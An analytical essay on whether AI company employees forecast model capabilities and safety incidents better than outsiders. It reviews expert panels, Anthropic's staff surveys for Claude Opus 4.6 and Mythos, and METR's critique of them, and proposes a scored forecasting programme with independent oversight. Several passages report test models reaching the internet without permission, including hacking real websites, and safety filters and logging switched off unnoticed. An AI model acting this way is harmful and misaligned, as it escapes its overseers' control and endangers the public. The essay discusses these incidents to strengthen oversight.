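In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. People may be enthusiastic about the field they have chosen, and AI happened to progress fast enough to justify some of that enthusiasm. For the same reason, an AI company's staff could have a good record of forecasting what models can do.

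Accuracy on the scored questions was also almost uncorrelated with participants' views of long-term risk. The participants most and least worried about AI had agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-term indicators, so few outcomes could show one group to be more accurate than the other. Correctly forecasting an AI system's mathematics score for 2025 is therefore poor evidence that someone is right about the risk of extinction by 2100.

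Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. If an AI company judged its own forecasters on rare incidents, simple formulas would be hard to beat there too.

### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

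The institute began a larger project in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its regular surveys of 339 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people working in the AI industry and policy researchers. Unlike most earlier surveys of AI experts, these use proper scoring rules to pay for accuracy.

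AI progress overtook several of the panel's forecasts within months. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the score came from solving 5 of 15 problems, so one or two lucky answers would have changed it noticeably.

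The panel next underestimated how soon AI agents would handle longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened before the survey closed.

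Progress in mathematics was a larger surprise. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of hard questions. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast was not bad, but a quarter of the experts had put the chance below 30%.

Superforecasters were sometimes less cautious than experts. For example, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. These examples also don't prove that the panel underestimates everything about AI. Test scores can rise long before companies change how they work, and many of the panel's questions are about jobs, investment and other outcomes that won't be known for years.

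The institute also corrected its wording of one result after readers objected. It had first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. Someone certain that 23% of them would say so could give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that all of them would.

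### Can anyone pick out the company staff?

The panel's data show which experts work for AI companies, but the institute mainly compares experts by field, not by employer. Twenty of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues record whether each expert works for a leading AI lab and use this to weight the results to match the people they invited.

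Computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy researchers made similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 20 if the groups did not differ. The institute took this as a reason to doubt the popular idea that employees of AI companies expect unusually fast progress.

That conclusion goes too far, because most of the industry group don't work for the five companies. Suppose the 20 who work for them give an event a 40% chance on average, while the other 56 and the people outside industry give it 20%. The industry average is then about 25%, only 5 points above the outsiders' average, even though the companies' staff are 20 points above everyone else.

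The institute could compare the 20 employees with the rest of the panel, but on a single question it could detect only a large difference. On the Millennium Prize question, for example, the middle half of the experts' forecasts ran from 30% to 81%, so the employees' average would have to differ from the other experts' by about 17 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Combining many questions would help, but the gain would be limited because people who are unusually hopeful on one AI question are often hopeful on others.

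Employees who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Leading labs employed 18% of the people the institute invited but 8% of those who took part, so lab staff were about 40% as likely to respond as other invitees. Some may have been too busy, and others may have worried about revealing confidential plans. Giving more weight to the lab staff who did respond corrects for how few they were, but it can't show what the others would have said.

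### Dated predictions from inside the companies

Quoting predictions selectively can make company leaders look brilliant or foolish, so a fairer sample follows a fixed rule. The sample here includes every settled prediction on the scorecard of AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), as it stood on 4 September, that came from someone who ran or worked for an AI company. It also includes any others quoted in *Introducing LEAP* whose deadlines have passed. This gives four predictions, all from the scorecard, because the only overdue one in *Introducing LEAP* is Elon Musk's, which the scorecard already includes.

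| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Website's verdict |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google | AI will make radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI will be smarter than any human | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |

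The rule leaves out the website's one correct forecast, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, because the scorecard doesn't link it to anyone at a company. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given the same achievement a 2.3% chance.

All four predictions were too early, but some were much closer than others. AI was writing most of the leading companies' code by late 2026, so Amodei was right about the direction, though later than he predicted. Altman's prediction is harder to judge, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a program joining the workforce.

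Four misses don't show how often company leaders are wrong, because the website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less reliable than ordinary ones. The verdicts are also one website's opinion. And no one can calculate a Brier score for a prediction that doesn't include a probability. Amodei's squared error on his prediction of 90% of code by 2025 was 0.36 if he meant it was 60% likely, but 0.90 if he meant 95%.

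Several bolder predictions are still open. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI to equal Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 make this look more plausible than it did to most of the expert panel, although mathematics is only one discipline. Altman expected artificial general intelligence before the end of Donald Trump's second term in January 2029. Musk gave a probability of about 100% that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. A forecast that confident will score either very well or very badly, but it can be scored only if people agree on how to measure the outcome.

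None of the four settled predictions was that a company would avoid an accident. They are also public statements by prominent people, so they may not match what those people privately believe, let alone what their staff believe. The engineers building the models in 2025 might have given more cautious forecasts anonymously, but no public record shows whether they would have.

### What insiders know

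Employees of AI companies can know facts that would improve almost anyone's forecast. For example, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

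An outsider who overestimates compute may misunderstand why models are improving. Suppose a company's new model performs as well as its old methods would have with eight times as much compute. An outsider thinks the company used four times as much compute and made its methods twice as efficient, while an employee knows that compute stayed the same and the methods became eight times as efficient. If a chip shortage then prevents the company from using more compute, the outsider will expect a twofold gain from the next round of improved methods, and the employee will expect an eightfold one.

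Staff may also know about a new model's abilities months before outsiders can test it. Anthropic employees who had used Mythos before METR measured it were probably better placed than the expert panel to forecast METR's result. Staff may know about safety problems early too. Many OpenAI employees presumably knew why the company had paused training in September 2026 well before it published its account in November.

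Only some employees have this advantage. Companies restrict access to their most sensitive projects, so someone who sells software subscriptions may know little more about the next model than the public. An engineer who does know more may not be able to use that knowledge in an outside survey without breaking her contract. The expert panel could therefore understate what company staff would forecast internally.

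Private information is also more easily used to forecast a model's abilities than to forecast harm. Knowing how much compute a model used may help someone predict its test scores, but the chance of a serious accident also depends on how customers use the model, whether safeguards work and how quickly people notice a problem. If employees all misunderstand one of these factors, their errors will be correlated even if they have access to confidential information.

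### What outsiders have at stake

Outsiders usually have less to lose from a pessimistic forecast. An engineer may own company shares, have friends on the team and hope for promotion, while a superforecaster who puts the chance of a serious incident at 30% risks only a worse score. Companies also benefit from impressive predictions about their products. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes The Economist as saying that marketing is part of the reason for grand claims about AI.

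Marketing would explain exaggerated claims about the speed of AI progress better than exaggerated claims about its danger. A company might gain from telling investors that its models will soon do most office work, but it has less obvious reason to advertise a 25% chance of disaster. Some people suspect that warnings about extinction also serve to make the technology sound powerful. That is possible, but nobody can test it from the warnings alone, because a worried executive and a cynical one would say the same thing.

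Outsiders can have social loyalties too. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the Effective Altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted under its announcement. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to specialize in its risks or to join a long tournament about them. In the later expert panel, 28% of participants had ties to the movement, compared with 14% of those invited, but giving participants with ties less weight did not meaningfully change the overall results.

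Superforecasters are also a small group who have spent years talking to each other. In the tournament, they predicted other people's forecasts better than the experts did, and the participants who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Their long acquaintance may explain this, so the advantage may not be evidence that the lower estimates are more reliable.

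AI models, which have no shares or colleagues, offer another source of forecasts. In September 2026, the institute asked four leading models about the same kind of catastrophe it had asked its panel about. Their median estimate was 6% by 2050, compared with the experts' 2%. The forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute had reported in July that a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting test, but that test covers only questions that resolve soon. The models are also not entirely outsiders, since AI companies trained them.

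### The missing safety record

Nobody appears to have published the comparison that matters most for an AI company, in which its staff and informed outsiders answer the same forecasting questions about safety incidents and test results and both groups are scored. Some companies include staff surveys in their reports on new models, but these surveys collect opinions rather than scored forecasts.

The expert panel has started to forecast harm, but its forecasts will take time to check. In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released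 the models.

Without a scored record, even the direction of insiders' bias on safety is unknown. Employees may underestimate danger because they own shares and trust their colleagues, or overestimate it because some joined to prevent a disaster and spend their days looking for faults. A company could easily have a safety team that expects too many incidents and a product team that expects too few. Their average forecast might then look well calibrated, as Google's prices did overall.

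We also don't know whether insiders' private information improves forecasts more than outsiders' independence does. Engineers running a model's tests probably have a large advantage in predicting next month's results. They may have only a small advantage in predicting whether a released model will contribute to a serious accident within two years, and a shared mistake about how people will use the model could outweigh that advantage. Evidence from tournaments and expert panels can't settle this, because their participants rarely had the confidential information that is supposed to help insiders.

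## What would a staff forecasting programme at an AI company need?

A staff forecasting programme would need to score forecasts against what actually happened, ask people inside and outside each project the same questions, and require someone to respond when the forecasts are alarming. Anthropic already consults its technical staff when it judges how dangerous a new model is, but it uses small surveys instead of scored forecasts.

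### Sixteen researchers and one question

Anthropic included a staff survey in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and again for Claude Opus 4.5. The survey became much more important in early 2026, because Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. That ability would be dangerous because such a model might speed up AI research faster than people could make the results safe. Anthropic wrote that its verdict on the model rested "primarily on an internal survey" of 16 technical staff.

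Anthropic asked whether the model had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who disagreed with the majority. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It published the result as 0 of 16.

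Anthropic had some reason to check the five yes answers, because several of those respondents had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But some of the eleven may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the company meant. Because Anthropic checked only the five, the number of yes answers could fall but not rise. The follow-up also shows that the organisers could link answers to names.

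Anthropic then used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low." METR reviewed the argument and the survey questions in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and found the evidence inadequate. It objected in particular that the lowest available answer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%.

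METR also thought the wording might encourage reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that the survey would help rule the higher danger level in or out, and the most important table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also considered 16 people a small sample. If 17% of the technical staff had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about one time in twenty.

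In its original review, METR (2026) complained that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Even after the follow-up, one of the five had never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different." METR thought it would be more accurate to report 15 negative answers and one missing answer. It expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared an updated review without the complaint.

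METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. It also agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

In April 2026, before METR published its review, Anthropic reported a similar survey about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

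| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Said it was likely to (Opus) or had a 50% chance (Mythos) within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Follow-up | Anthropic contacted these five | None |
| Published result | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18 and 4 of 18 |

Anthropic suspected that the Mythos numbers would also have fallen after a "clarifying dialogue," but published them unchanged. This was an improvement because readers could see the disagreement. The decision depended mainly on the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the company's safety policy and had talked to employees and watched how they worked.

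Staff also estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR later said it suspected these estimates were too high, in comments Anthropic printed in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. If staff overrate a model's usefulness, they may also overrate its ability to replace a colleague. That would make the survey results more alarming, while the wording METR criticised would make them more reassuring. Nobody can tell which effect was larger, because Anthropic had no outcome to compare with the answers.

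Anthropic reported no new survey of this kind when it assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could automate research. It relied on daily use, unpublished indicators and a test called CoBench. In CoBench, a model receives an old snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%.

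"What will the next model score on CoBench?" would be a better forecasting question than whether a model could replace a colleague, because running the test gives the answer. The answer also isn't obvious in advance, since newer models don't always score higher. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model.

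### When employees bet in public

Employees of AI companies can already bet on what they know, though their employers increasingly forbid it. The Information reported that bets on a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on public prediction markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not reveal the person's name or trades, but its policy prohibits staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

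There may have been other cases. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* cites an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet. These signs justify suspicion, but a lucky gambler with a new account would show much the same ones.

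The problem extends beyond AI companies. Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 for insider trading, as Roberts (2026) reported in *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*. Parisi, in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, mentions allegations that employees of Google and KPMG also profited from inside information.

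Employers have responded with new rules. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) describes limits that cover contractors as well as employees. At least half of the American banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system restrict their staff's personal bets, according to Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*

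An internal play-money market avoids the main objections to these bets. Employees trade only with each other, so they don't take money from strangers who know less, and the company receives the information instead of losing it. But a prize for accurate forecasting is still a personal gain from confidential information. A company with a policy like OpenAI's should therefore write an explicit exception for the market, or cautious employees may not take part.

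An employee willing to break the rules could use the internal price to trade on a public market. Suppose staff put the chance of a model's release by June at 80%, while a public contract that pays $1 if the release happens sells for 50 cents. An employee who saw the internal price could buy the contract and expect a 60% return without knowing anything else about the model. A company could reduce this temptation by running a prediction poll and showing the results to only a few people.

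### The same questions for three groups

METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, describe how long each had used the model, use neutral wording, and let respondents answer with any percentage. Those changes would improve the survey, but they wouldn't show whether the staff were biased. No AI company is known to have tried the rest of the design, so it has to be inferred from the record of corporate prediction markets.

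To find out where bias comes from, the company would ask the same questions of project insiders, other staff and a panel of outsiders cleared to see confidential material. Each employee would forecast every project, so an engineer would count as an insider on her own project and as other staff on the rest. If she is optimistic only about her own project, the cause is more likely to be her position than her temperament.

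Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted the principle of giving outsiders the access a standing panel would need. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning in a pilot assessment. A standing panel would be a larger commitment.

Everyone would send their forecasts to an outside administrator before discussing the questions. The administrator would seal and date them, and score any later revisions separately.

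The judge who resolves the questions would need the power to search company records. thezvi writes that models in one of Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. If staff had been forecasting whether a model would reach the internet without permission, a judge who waited for incident reports would have ruled that none had, and would have rewarded the forecasters who thought it least likely.

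In this example with invented numbers, a company has three projects and asks 20 questions about each over a year. All 60 questions are about whether something bad will happen, such as outside testers getting past a safeguard within 20 hours. The table shows each group's average forecast under five possible results.

| Project insiders | Other staff | Outside panel | Bad events | Likely explanation |
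|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20% | 38% | 41% | 24 of 60 (40%) | Project-level bias |
| 20% | 22% | 41% | 24 of 60 (40%) | Company-wide bias |
| 39% | 41% | 42% | 24 of 60 (40%) | No clear bias |
| 20% | 38% | 41% | 12 of 60 (20%) | Insiders had better information |
| 20% | 21% | 22% | 24 of 60 (40%) | An error that the outsiders shared |

When project insiders give bad events a lower probability than outsiders do, they may be biased or better informed, and the company can't tell which until it knows how many of those events happened. A director who saw insiders at 20% and outsiders at 41% in January couldn't yet tell which group was wrong.

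Agreement between the groups doesn't prove accuracy either. If all three groups forecast a probability of about 20% but 40% of the events happen, they may have relied on the same mistaken briefing. The company could test this by giving half of the outside panel the raw test results without the company's summary.

Sixty questions are enough to detect an error this large. If the true chance of each event were 20%, about 12 would happen, and rarely more than 18. But a bias of five percentage points would add only three events, too few to distinguish from bad luck. Each project's 20 questions should also cover different safeguards, so that a single fault can't determine most of the answers.

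A company shouldn't simply ignore a group whose forecasts are biased. Suppose the project insiders gave a 35% chance to each of the 24 events that happened and 10% to each of the 36 that didn't, for an average of 20%, while the outside panel gave 41% to all 60. The insiders' forecasts are far too low, but their Brier score is 0.175, compared with 0.240 for the outsiders (lower is better), because the insiders could tell which safeguards were weak. Adding 20 percentage points to every insider forecast would improve their score to 0.135. The company couldn't know the right correction during the first year, but it could apply it in the second and check whether it still worked.

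### Who receives the forecasts?

If forecasts go only to the head of the project, who has the most to lose from them, that person can decide whether anyone else sees them. The administrator should send them to the board and an outside body at the same time. At Anthropic, that body might be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the company's management.

The Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The trustees may have had good reasons, but the case suggests that forecasts should arrive automatically, because a right to request them can easily go unused.

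The outside panel should also be able to publish a summary without the company's approval. METR discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. The panel would need similar terms, since a company is most likely to want a veto when the panel is more worried than the staff.

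Recipients must also be required to respond, because managers at Google and officials in Washington could ignore forecasts without consequence. For example, if a forecast put the chance of a serious incident within six months of a release above 10%, the project's head would have to reply in writing within a week, saying what the company will change or why the forecast is wrong. The board would receive the reply together with the forecasters' best arguments.

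The threshold should apply to each group separately. If project insiders say 3%, other staff say 4% and the outside panel says 20%, the overall average is 9%, and nobody would have to explain why the outsiders were so worried.

The project's head should also have to state a probability, so that these replies don't become a formality. A manager who dismisses a 15% forecast as alarmist would have to write down, say, 2%, and the administrator would score it with everyone else's. After 20 such replies, the board could see whether the manager or the forecasters had been more accurate.

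Most of these warnings would not be followed by an incident. If 20 perfectly calibrated forecasts average 15%, about three of the 20 incidents will happen. A board that expects every warning to come true will soon stop reading them, so the administrator should report how many incidents the forecasts implied alongside how many happened.

A fixed threshold also gives managers a reason to press staff to forecast 9% instead of 11%. Sealing the forecasts makes this harder. The board could also replace the single cut-off with a requirement for longer replies as the probability rises.

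### Secrecy, lawsuits and staff time

Each additional forecaster might leak a confidential test result. The company can reduce this risk by giving outsiders access on its own premises and letting only the administrator see all the forecasts. But tighter restrictions leave the outside panel and other staff knowing less, which makes it harder to tell bias from ignorance.

Employees' worries about safety already leak without a forecasting programme. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relays an Axios report that employees at both companies fear their most advanced internal models have become too powerful to release safely. Readers can't tell how many employees are worried or what they expect to happen. A board could learn both from sealed forecasts by 200 employees, and staff who thought the board was listening might have less reason to talk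 to reporters.

The forecasts, like recorded market prices, could also hurt the company in court, because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal records through a process called discovery. A written reply showing that managers took a warning seriously and added safeguards might help the company's defence. Lawyers might still advise asking vaguer questions or deleting old forecasts, but either would leave the company without the record it needs to measure bias.

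The cost in wages would be modest. If 40 employees each spend ten minutes on each of 60 questions a year, they use 400 hours. At $200 an hour, within the range Yagudin and colleagues considered, that costs $80,000. Ten outsiders spending 20 minutes on each question would add 200 hours and $40,000. Writing good questions and paying a judge to search the records could easily cost more than the forecasting. The busiest employees would also be the hardest to replace as forecasters, because an engineer who knows enough to predict whether a safeguard will fail is often the one who should be fixing it.

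### When a low forecast is false comfort

The most serious danger would be that a low forecast leads a company to stop looking for problems. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low, but later changed the rating to low. The Next Web reports that the company did not notice for 11 months that its bioweapon filters were off for some of its contractors. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the filters that block dangerous answers, as well as the logging that would have revealed the gap.

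When Anthropic later searched the conversations from that period, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from its own teams. Employees who didn't know about the setting would have sincerely forecast a low chance of such a failure. Neither anonymity nor prizes would have changed their answers, and an outside panel that relied on the company's logs would have agreed with them.

Forecasters can also answer only the questions they are given. A company could ask staff to propose questions anonymously and pay a prize when one uncovers a real fault. An engineer who sees even a 5% chance that the filters are off somewhere would then have a reason to suggest checking.

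A 3% chance of a serious incident may seem acceptable for one model, but if the company releases 20 models with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one incident is 46%. The board should therefore see the combined risk of a year's releases as well as the forecast for each one.

A company could also let a high forecast delay a release but never let a low one authorise it. The model would still have to pass the same tests and outside reviews even if every forecaster said 1%. Managers would then gain less by pressing staff for a low number, although a low number would still save them from having to write a reply.
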